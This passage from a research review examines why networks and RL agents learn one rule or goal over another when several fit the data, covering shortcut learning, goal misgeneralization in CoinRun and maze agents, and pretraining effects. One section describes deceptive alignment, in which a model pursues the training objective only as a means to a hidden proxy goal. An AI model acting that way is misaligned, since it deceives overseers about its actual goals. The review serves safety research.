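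Changing the number of patterns in a bank changes how complex the watermark rule is but not how well it fits the data, and few experiments vary the complexity gap between rules while holding fit constant.

To predict the switch, the researchers calculated a total code length for each candidate rule. This was the rule's prequential code length, measured separately, plus its loss per example times the number of examples. They measured the loss on the original data, using a network that had learned only that rule's feature. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, because a network that has learned only the rough outline of a digit has a shorter code length but is less accurate than one that has learned handwriting in detail. The predicted switch is the dataset size at which the candidate with the shortest total code length changes from one feature to another.

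They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on datasets of many sizes, stopping each network when its loss stopped improving. They trained ten networks per size up to 500 examples and three per size above that. To see what a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

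In the first scenario, colour was right 75% of the time, shape was always right, and there was no watermark. A rule based on colour needs about 0.81 more bits per example than a perfect rule based on shape. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data, as the formula predicts.

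In the second scenario, the two groups were equally large, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers put 50 patterns in each bank and flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. The colours followed the flipped labels, so a network that had memorized all 100 patterns could get every label right. Shape was the simpler rule, but encoding the labels with it took about 0.61 more bits per example. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Memorized watermarks are useless on images with unfamiliar ones, so more data made the networks less robust, contrary to the usual lesson about shortcuts.

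Larger banks delayed this second switch (a figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the text and the formula both indicate a delay). The correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points covers all these settings. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which the correlation alone doesn't show, because it could have been the same if every prediction had been ten times too large.

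Marty and colleagues conclude that a network may learn a robust rule only when the amount of training data falls within a certain range. With too little data it learns a simple shortcut, and with too much it learns a complex rule that exploits quirks of the training set. They suggest that limiting the data could act as a form of regularization. The simplicity argument about goals concerns the lower end of that range, where the intended goal is too complex. The upper end matters when the labels or rewards contain predictable errors, because a rule that reproduces those errors then fits better than the intended one. A bias towards simplicity helps the network learn the intended rule until there is enough data to overcome that bias.

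The account assumes that the candidate rules use entirely separate features, so it predicts an abrupt switch from one rule to another. Real networks blended the features near the switching point. The evidence also comes only from small, fully connected networks on a toy task.

### Memorizing and generalizing

A similar trade-off can occur within a single training run. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied Transformers that must infer a task from the examples in their input. In one of their three settings, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. During training, the draws come from a fixed set of $D$ urns.

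Two strategies do well. A memorizing network stores the mix of each of the $D$ training urns and infers from the draws so far which urn they came from. A generalizing network treats the urn as new and estimates its mix from those draws. The generalizing strategy is simpler and also works on new urns, but it fits the training data slightly less well. The description of the memorizing strategy has to include every training urn's mix, so it gets longer as $D$ grows.

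The researchers measured the length of each strategy by compressing its program together with any data it needs, and taking the smallest file that several compressors produced. This measure makes no reference to the network. They then modelled the log odds of memorizing ($M$) against generalizing ($G$) after $N$ training steps as

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big),$$

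where $\Delta L$ is the average loss that memorizing saves, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the two lengths. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, this is the two-part formula in different units. A positive $\alpha$ means that further training adds evidence more and more slowly. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the switching time

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

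If $\alpha$ were one half, halving the loss gap would make the switch take four times as long, whereas two-part coding predicts twice as long. As the loss gap approaches zero, the switching time again goes to infinity. Wurgaft and colleagues note that if their formula holds beyond the settings they tested, a network with enough training tasks would keep generalizing no matter how long it trained.

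With a moderate number of tasks, the networks began close to the generalizing strategy and later moved to the memorizing one. In the model, a network's output is an average of the two strategies, weighted by their probabilities, so this shift can be gradual. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to part of the data from 11 training runs in each setting. Averaged over many variations, the match between the model's predictions and the networks' outputs was an $R^2$ of 0.97 on linear regression, 0.92 agreement on classification, and a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns.

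This is better evidence for a description length fixed in advance than Marty and colleagues provide, because a file compressor is not designed around Transformers. It is not conclusive, since the fitted exponent $\beta$ can compensate for much of the difference between a program's length and how hard the program is for a network to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues call their assumption of a simple relation between the two a crucial limitation. They also chose settings where two strategies explain nearly all of the behaviour.

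Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted exponent $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. Larger networks may therefore penalize complexity less, though all the networks tested were small.

### Features that are easy to pick up

If two rules are equally long, the formula predicts that a network will favor the one that fits better from the start. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can favor the one that fits less well. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is close to salience. In some of their experiments, both hidden quantities were 90% accurate. In others, the amplified quantity (the shortcut) was less accurate than the other (the core feature).

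The core feature and the shortcut are correlated, so even an ideal classifier uses some of both. When the core feature is 90% accurate and the shortcut is 85% accurate, with the correlation the researchers chose, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier does. When the shortcut's amplitude was large enough, networks relied more on it than on the core feature, even though it was less accurate.

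If each rule uses only the sign of its quantity, encoding the labels takes about 0.14 more bits per example with the 85% rule than with the 90% rule, or about 450 more bits over the 3,200 training examples. A two-part learner would choose the 85% rule only if the 90% rule took over 450 more bits to describe, yet both rules just check the sign of one quantity. The advantage $s$ in the log odds can evidently be equivalent to hundreds of bits. Hermann and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data in these comparisons, so it isn't clear whether more data would have removed the bias.

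They also derived how a feature's amplitude and accuracy trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. Under several simplifying approximations, a network with ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's amplitude and $\mu_i$ increases with its accuracy. A linear network has no such bias. Accuracies of 90%, 85% and 60% correspond to $\mu$ of about 1.28, 1.04 and 0.25. The ReLU network would be more sensitive to the 85% feature than to the 90% feature if the 85% feature's amplitude were more than about 1.24 times as large. The 60% feature would need about five times the amplitude of the 90% feature.

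Standard image networks behaved similarly on photographs of birds against land or water, where the kind of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised that accuracy, even though neither change affects how well the background predicts the label.

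Hermann and colleagues could separate availability from fit because they set the amplitude themselves. Measuring availability from a trained model is less reliable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut became more correlated with the label, so the measurement partly reflects fit.

### When the simple rule gets in the way

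A rule can be harder to learn when a simpler one is present, and measuring each rule's code length separately doesn't capture this effect. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on a complex parity rule that was always right. A simpler parity rule, computed from different input bits, agreed with it on a set fraction of the examples. The simpler rule slowed the learning of the complex one, even though the networks received fresh examples throughout training. This happened even when the two rules were almost equally complex.

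Their explanation concerns the error that remains after the network has learned the simple rule. Suppose its confidence in that rule is $q$, which is the right level. On the share $q$ of examples where the rules agree, the remaining error is $1-q$. On the other $1-q$ of examples it is $q$. The pull towards the complex rule is therefore proportional to $2q(1-q)$. It would be $\tfrac12$ if the simple rule were uninformative, so the simple rule weakens it by a factor of

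$$4q(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.9$ the factor is 0.36. At $q = 0.99$ it is about 0.04, which makes the pull 25 times weaker than a factor of 1 would, though the networks still eventually learned the complex rule. At $q = 1$ the factor is zero, because no error remains for the complex rule to correct. The calculation thus leads to the same conclusion about ambiguous data as two-part coding, without using description length.

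Qiu and colleagues also found that the networks learned the two rules in largely separate groups of neurons. The neurons for the simple rule persisted after the networks had switched to the complex rule, especially when $q$ was high. This helps explain why networks switch gradually.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that interference from a shortcut can keep a network from learning a rule it could otherwise learn. The label in their data is the parity of two inputs out of $d$, and a third input matches the label on all but a small share of examples. If that share shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, a network with one hidden layer gets nearly every matching example right and nearly every counterexample wrong. This happens even when the network trains on enough data to learn the parity if the third input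 were uninformative. In one version of the theorem, it trains on more data than that by a factor that grows as a power of $d$. The result also depends on the number of training steps and the size of the starting weights, which a formula that counts only examples leaves out.

One of their simulations shows how badly a code that lists attributes can predict what is learned. It had 100 inputs, and 10% of the examples were counterexamples to the single-input rule. Naming a second input takes about 7 more bits, and the single-input rule loses 0.47 bits per example, so two-part coding with that code predicts a switch to the parity rule after about 15 examples. Each training step used 5,000 examples, yet the single input suppressed the parity rule for most of the run.

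In other runs with more counterexamples, the weight on the single input grew, then shrank, and several neurons learned the parity rule after about 500 steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with an idealized model of one neuron, in which the parity component grows at a rate of $2r(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$, where $r$ is the share of counterexamples. Reducing $r$ from 10% to 1% slows this growth about fourfold. In two-part coding, the same change delays the switch about sixfold. The two slowdowns are roughly similar, although one is measured in steps and the other in examples. A network can therefore respond to counterexamples much as a two-part coder would, even if description length isn't what delays its switch.

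## Which goal do reinforcement learning agents pursue when several earn the same reward?

Several teams have shown since 2021 that agents trained on ambiguous data often pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. It is much less clear why an agent learns one goal rather than another. The early experiments didn't measure how complex the competing goals were, and later ones suggest that salience, chance and earlier training affect the outcome.

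### The first demonstrations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, published at a conference in 2022). They adapted games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, and trained agents that saw only the screen. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

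An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, the trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did run past coins.

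Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right, and found more evidence for moving right. The agent's network had a second output, the critic, that estimated future reward but didn't choose actions. The critic had learned to value a location instead, so a single network can contain two different proxies.

In a version of Hubinger's maze, a mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the only route to the gem led through the line. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an earlier version in which an agent trained on a yellow gem almost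 always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

In the keys-and-chests game, only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. It occasionally got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

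Shah, Varma and colleagues added more cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one, an agent in a gridworld earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The agent learned continuously, without resets. At first it rarely chopped anything. As it improved, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and it usually kept between six and nine standing.

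While the agent was still bad at chopping, more chopping served both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably", so its experience up to then fit both goals. This evidence comes from a single training run, because one agent learned from all 256 copies of the environment.

In the same team's monster gridworld, apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby during training. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, so it collected fewer apples. Shah and colleagues note that training contained information that could distinguish the goals, since the agent never earned a reward for picking up a shield. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

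### Did these agents learn the simpler goal?

A common reading of these results is that each agent learned the simplest goal that worked. "Go to the end of the level" is shorter than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and "collect shields and apples" is shorter than "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples". One argument for this reading, an informal version of the measure based on volume in parameter space, is that a simpler goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so training is more likely to find it.

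None of these studies measured or varied the complexity of the goals. Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because they use simpler features or provide feedback more often. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that agents in CoinRun learn to move right because that goal is simple in terms of actions. The experiments didn't test these hypotheses.

In CoinRun, which goal is simpler depends on how the goals are described. In words, the intended goal, "get the coin", is no longer than "go to the end". In terms of actions, moving right is very simple, because the agent can mostly repeat one action. In terms of pixels, a coin is a small yellow pattern that looks much the same everywhere. Hubinger expected agents to favour proxies that are simple in terms of their input data, and by that standard the coin might well be the simpler goal.

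The order of learning could also explain the result. An agent that drifts right will reach some coins before it can recognize one. Once it reaches nearly all of them, it has little error left from which to learn that coins matter. This would be the same kind of interference that Qiu and colleagues found in supervised networks, and it could favour moving right regardless of which goal has the shorter description.

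In the tree gridworld, the simple and complex goals no longer earned the same reward after the trees ran out. The agent's later behaviour might look like a switch from the simple goal to the complex one, and it shows that the agent learned from evidence against indiscriminate chopping. It doesn't show which goal the agent would have kept if both had continued to earn the same reward.

Later researchers found much of the cause of agents' choice between colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in their simplified maze, changing only the random seed between runs of each experiment. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in the red and green grids but not in the blue, so an agent can learn to find it using either the red or the green grid.

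One experiment tested 100 agents that had been trained to reach a yellow line against a black background. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to favour a yellow gem over a red line, which makes sense if they were looking for green, since yellow in RGB images is a mix of red and green. Their preference between the red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation between agents in the choice between the gem and the red line. Shape may explain some of the rest. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the yellow gem.

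Description length can't explain why one agent relied on red and another on green, since "look in the first grid" and "look in the second grid" are equally long. The illustrative design predicts this rough split for goals that are equally long and equally salient. With textured backgrounds, far more agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, possibly because the textures weren't spread evenly across the three grids. The background may therefore have changed which grid was easier to use, even though the agents' goal and reward stayed the same.

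The results also show that chance can determine an agent's goal, a form of path dependence. An experimenter who trained a single agent and found that it preferred green might get the opposite result with another random seed.

### How much evidence displaces a proxy?

Adding training levels where the goals conflict shows how much evidence an agent needs before it stops pursuing a proxy. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. One commenter on the 2021 post read the graph as showing that misgeneralization became about a third as frequent. The proxy was harder to remove in the corner maze, where Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

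The same commenter suggested that "go to the top right corner" might take fewer corrective examples to displace than "move right", because it is more complex and so may be closer in complexity to the intended goal. The same prediction follows from two-part coding, where the number of examples needed for a switch is proportional to the complexity gap. But the commenter also noted that CoinRun needed very few corrective levels, even though its gap may be larger.

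Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a more systematic comparison by varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed far fewer of these levels in the maze with cheese and a dish than in the other two environments. The dish and the cheese are both objects, so their descriptions may be similar in length, which would fit the prediction. But these thresholds are weak evidence about complexity, because nobody measured the differences in description length, and the reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy also varies between environments.

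To illustrate their theorem about rare distinguishing levels, suppose the total reward for each level is between 0 and 1, and one level in a thousand distinguishes the goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average can leave the proxy in place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train on the levels with the highest regret, which is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does well when the cheese is in the corner and badly when it is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high regret will select more levels with the cheese outside the corner. They prove that a policy that comes close to minimizing its worst-case regret can't misgeneralize within the set of levels the program can choose from.

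All the regret-based methods tested worked in the corner maze when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals, which was too few for ordinary training. When given the true best score for each level, the most flexible method worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Agents rarely score well there by chance, so the estimates were unreliable.

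A regret-based search can't find levels that distinguish the goals if the training set has none, unless it can create them. Regret-based methods change the training data, so they are useful for correcting a proxy goal, but they don't show why the agent adopted it.

### Preferences between coloured shapes

The most detailed study so far, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examines what agents prefer after learning a goal with two features. Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach a particular object, such as a red cross. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, so shorter routes scored higher. The 12 training goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

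If the maze contains only a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether it pursues red things, crosses, red crosses alone, or any object at all. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the 8 red or black objects, which added 96 agents. For a second analysis, they trained more agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. This brought the total to 298 agents.

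The tests paired objects of four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a training goal. Each agent faced each of the 276 pairs in 100 mazes, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The researchers first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object a score like a chess rating, where a 200-point advantage means a 76% chance of being chosen. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted its choices on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents had never had to choose between the objects in these pairs during training, so this consistency wasn't guaranteed.

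Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest effect of the trained features, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But there were exceptions, such as the agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

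Description length doesn't explain this. "Red" and "cross" each name one feature. With three colours and four shapes to choose from, naming a colour takes about 1.6 bits and naming a shape takes 2, so a prior based on these lengths would, at full strength, slightly favour colour, with odds of about 4 to 3. "Cross" and "diamond" have the same length in this code, yet only one of them outweighed red. They differ in salience, the term $s$ in the formula for the log odds.

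The preference for shape is also the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found in their maze, where agents preferred colour. Both teams used convolutional networks, but the networks, images and objects differed. A preference for "the simpler feature" would explain both results only if colour was simpler in one maze and shape in the other. An experimenter would have to establish that independently of which feature the agents preferred.

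### How an earlier goal affects a later one

In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to prefer red even more, but it preferred crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

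The training curves suggest why. When the goal changed, an agent's reward often fell sharply and then recovered. But for some agents it didn't fall, because they already pursued a feature of the new goal. An agent that heads for anything red will reach a red cross, so it has little need to learn about crosses.

Brown and Young describe this with a model they call latent policy gradients. It simulates the agent's preferences directly, without simulating its 4.8 million network parameters:

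1. A list $\phi$ records which of ten features an object has.
2. Ten hidden numbers, $w$, represent what the agent has learned so far.
3. A table $S$, the same for every agent, determines how strongly each feature affects learning. It also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another.
4. The object's value to the agent is $\phi \cdot Sw$, and objects with higher values are more likely to be chosen.
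5. Each stage of training adjusts $w$ to raise the value of that stage's goal, and the next stage starts from the result.

If there is no distractor and training continues until the value stops rising, the adjustment has an exact form:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi.$$

Here $\phi$ describes the goal object, and $1/\tau$ is the value the object reaches by the end of training. The numerator is how much value the goal still lacks. The $S^{\top}\phi$ at the end gives the direction of change.

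Geometrically, the formula treats $w$ as a point in space. The points where the goal has its final value lie on a flat surface, and training moves $w$ straight to the nearest point on it. A second stage then moves $w$ straight to a second surface. Each move changes $w$ no more than necessary, so what the first stage taught remains except in the direction of the second move.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces the observed patterns. It ignores effects between features and assumes the agent starts with no preferences. The features' fitted strengths are roughly 9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Each stage splits the shortfall in the goal's value between the goal's two features in proportion to their strengths. The table sets the goal's final value to 1.

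| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.56, so the second stage has to add only 0.44. Two thirds of that goes to the cross shape, which ends up at 0.29, compared with 0.67 when the order is reversed. In this simplified version, the order wouldn't matter if the two goals shared no feature, because neither stage would affect the other. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only between goals that shared a feature.

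The full model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the mismatch between predicted and observed choice frequencies. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that ignored everything before the last stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier training mattered. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153.

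The order of training therefore had little effect on preferences overall, although it could matter a lot for particular pairs of goals. Some agents were trained in only one stage, which makes the average effect of order look smaller. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the model to one-stage agents and used it to predict the preferences of two-stage agents. Ignoring order then raised the error from 0.185 to 0.202. The researchers caution that their model may not fully capture order effects.

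The study's main weakness is that it used only one random seed for each sequence of training goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much a seed can matter, so differences between two individual agents may be due to chance. Averages over many agents are more reliable, but some of the study's averages cover only a few. Without distractors, only three one-stage agents trained on each shape and four on each colour. The study also used only one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the biases of convolutional networks.

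### Are learned goals sticky?

In *Sticky goals* (2022), Hubinger proposed an experiment on a related question about deceptive alignment, in which a model does what training rewards only because this serves some other long-term goal. Suppose a model has learned a proxy goal and then learns what its training is meant to achieve. Further training could replace the proxy with the training objective, or it could keep the proxy but make it long-term, so that the model pursues the training objective as a means to its own goal. Hubinger thought it unclear which would happen. The answer depends partly on how hard an existing goal is to displace, which he called its stickiness.

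He also argued that making a proxy long-term should take about the same change however complex the training objective is, while building a reference to that objective into the network should get harder as the objective becomes more complex. He therefore expected training to favor deception once the objective was complex enough, almost regardless of stickiness.

One commenter objected that a deceptive model must also represent the training objective to pursue it as a means to its own goal. Another replied that the model could work out the objective each time it ran, without storing it in the weights. The first thought the machinery for working it out would also add complexity, but later accepted Hubinger's position for the case where simplicity bias alone determines the result.

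Hubinger suggested a test in which an agent is trained to build houses out of diamonds in one area of Minecraft. The experimenter would then lock it out of that area and reward it for collecting diamonds. Between these sessions, the agent could act freely without reward. If it went back to building houses, the original goal would have survived, with diamonds as a means to it. If it kept collecting diamonds, training had probably replaced the goal. He also proposed a version for language models. The experimenter would train a model to imitate one website's users, then train it to write comments that pass as another site's, and check whether the first style returned.

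One commenter expected to bet against stickiness in the Minecraft version at 10 to 1, predicting that the agent would leave the houses unbuilt more than 90% of the time. Another doubt was that such an agent might not reason well enough about means and ends. One suggestion was to check first that some other learned ability survives the second round of training, since otherwise a negative result might only mean that the new training had erased everything.

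Brown and Young's agents kept their preferences for features of the first goal through 3 million steps of training on another goal, which makes complete erasure less likely in similar settings. But reaching a red cross was never a means of reaching a blue diamond, so the experiment can't show whether training leads agents to pursue a new goal as a means to an old one. In the two-stage experiments without distractors, the second-stage mazes also contained no blue diamonds, so the old preferences may have persisted simply because the agents had no chance to learn that going to blue diamonds no longer earned reward.

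A stronger test of stickiness would keep the old goal object in the second stage as a distractor, so that going to it wasted time. If the agent's preference for that object lasted much longer than other learned behaviour that had stopped being useful, that would suggest goals are especially hard to displace. Researchers would still need the Minecraft experiment to find out whether the agent had come to treat the new goal as a means to the old one.

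### Varying complexity at equal reward

Brown and Young's data include goals of different lengths that earn the same reward. "Red crosses only" names two features, so it takes about twice as many bits to describe as "red" or "cross" alone. An agent would behave as if it had the longer goal only if it valued red crosses more than the sum of the values it gave to red and to cross.

When fitted to each agent's choices, a model that added a value for colour to a value for shape did nearly as well as one that gave every object its own value. The additive model achieved about 88% of the other model's improvement over random guessing. This resembles the preference for low-degree rules that Abbe and colleagues found in supervised networks, since a sum of features has degree 1 and a bonus for a combination of two features has degree 2.

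However, this result is limited evidence for simplicity bias. A network might respond to a red diamond because it looks partly like a red cross, without favouring shorter goals in general. The agents also gave some value to both "red" and "cross" rather than choosing one of these short goals. The gap in complexity between a one-feature goal and a two-feature goal is nearly the same for every training object, so the data can't show whether the preference grows with the gap.

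A preliminary search found no agent experiment published by early October 2026 that varies the description length of goals while keeping their reward equal. Such an experiment could adapt the coloured-shape mazes by giving the objects more features, as in the illustrative room with two objects. Brown and Young's measurements of salience would help in choosing those features, because even a cross and a diamond, which are similar in description, differed greatly in their effect.

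## How does pretraining change which rule is learned?

Almost all the networks described so far started training from random weights. A language model is usually pretrained first, learning to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. If several rules fit the fine-tuning data, what the model learned in pretraining can determine which one it adopts.

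One possible explanation is that pretraining shortens the descriptions of some rules by giving a language model concepts that a fresh network would have to build. Marty and colleagues note that a learner's basic operations can contain prior knowledge about a task, which changes the length of a rule's description. In the toy language for goals, parity had the shorter description only when the language already included XOR.

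Suppose that every fine-tuning sentence with label 1 contains the word "the" and has a main verb in the "-ing" form, while every sentence with label 0 has neither. A network could use either feature, but finding the main verb requires some grammar. The code lengths in this table are invented.

| Network | "Contains *the*" (bits) | "Main verb in *-ing* form" (bits) | Odds under the full-strength prior |
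|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 15 | 300 | $2^{285}$ to 1 for *the* |
| Some pretraining | 6 | 12 | 64 to 1 for *the* |
| Much pretraining | 9 | 5 | 16 to 1 for the verb |

For the fresh network, most of the 300 bits describe how to find a main verb. After some pretraining, the network can already do that, so specifying each rule only requires naming a concept. In an efficient code, the name of a concept used in a share $p$ of the network's predictions is $-\log_2 p$ bits long. A 12-bit name means the network uses the concept once in 4,096 predictions, and a 5-bit name means once in 32. In this example, having the concept narrows the gap in description length, but the order reverses only when the network also uses the concept often.

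### Features that are easy to extract

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether code lengths measured in advance can predict what a network learns. They started from a puzzle about BERT, a 2018 language model. After fine-tuning, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences contain the same words. Yet earlier researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

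The researchers hypothesized that which rule a network learns depends on how easily it can extract each feature and on how many training examples contradict the easier one. They measured extractability as prequential code length, training the network on each feature separately. They first tested a small LSTM without pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was "contains a 2", and the reliable rule was one of four, including "contains a 1" and "the first number equals the last". At first, each of the 200,000 training sequences satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then replaced up to half of them with sequences that satisfied only the shortcut.

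"Contains a 1" had a code length of about 290 bits, slightly less than the shortcut's. The network learned it without error when one training sequence in a thousand contradicted the shortcut. "The first number equals the last" had a code length of about 398,000 bits, and the network failed to learn it even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut. Both rules can be written in a line of code, so program length would not have predicted the difference. The larger figure isn't a literal measure of complexity, since 200,000 yes-or-no labels can be sent one by one in 200,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues explain that their classifiers overfitted when trained on little data and so predicted worse than guessing.

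In their main experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained language models (BERT, T5, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and an LSTM with pretrained representations of single words to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Each of the 20 datasets paired a grammatical rule with a shortcut. In one, the verb in every grammatical sentence agreed with both its subject (the rule) and the nearest noun (the shortcut). Each dataset started with 2,000 examples, and the researchers recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model's performance became nearly perfect.

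Models needed fewer counterexamples when the grammatical feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the grammatical feature was the easier of the two, models learned it even if the fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples. A pretrained model can therefore learn the intended rule from fully ambiguous data if pretraining has made that rule easy enough to extract.

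Here the researchers knew the code lengths independently of which rule the model later adopted. But those lengths measure how much data that particular model needs to learn each feature, so the circularity objection still limits what they explain. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes the preference, and suggest testing this by changing extractability through an intermediate round of training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the question to fine-tuning with rewards and, as the title indicates, found a similar bias.

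### Learning to rely on grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They also used the public version of RoBERTa, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

Each model was fine-tuned on 20 ambiguous tasks that paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or the presence of "the". The test sentences came from different templates, and in them the two features required opposite answers. Control tasks with only one feature to learn checked whether a model could use that feature at all.

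Most models passed these controls, including for grammatical features, though models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the grammatical features poorly. Yet on ambiguous data, all the models the researchers had pretrained themselves relied mostly on surface features. Only the public RoBERTa showed a consistent bias towards grammar, and even it often used the surface feature. This matches the distinction in the invented example between having a concept and having a short name for it.

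Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that only the grammatical rule fitted. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these examples to switch to the grammatical rule. Two-part coding can express these percentages in bits. Each training set had about 10,000 examples, so encoding the labels with the surface rule takes about 110 extra bits if 0.1% of the examples contradict it, about 300 if 0.3% do, and about 800 if 1% do.

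| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at the switch | Initial advantage of the surface rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | switch not complete at 1% | more than 800 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 300 to 800 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 110 to 300 |
| About 30 billion | near 0% | near 0 |

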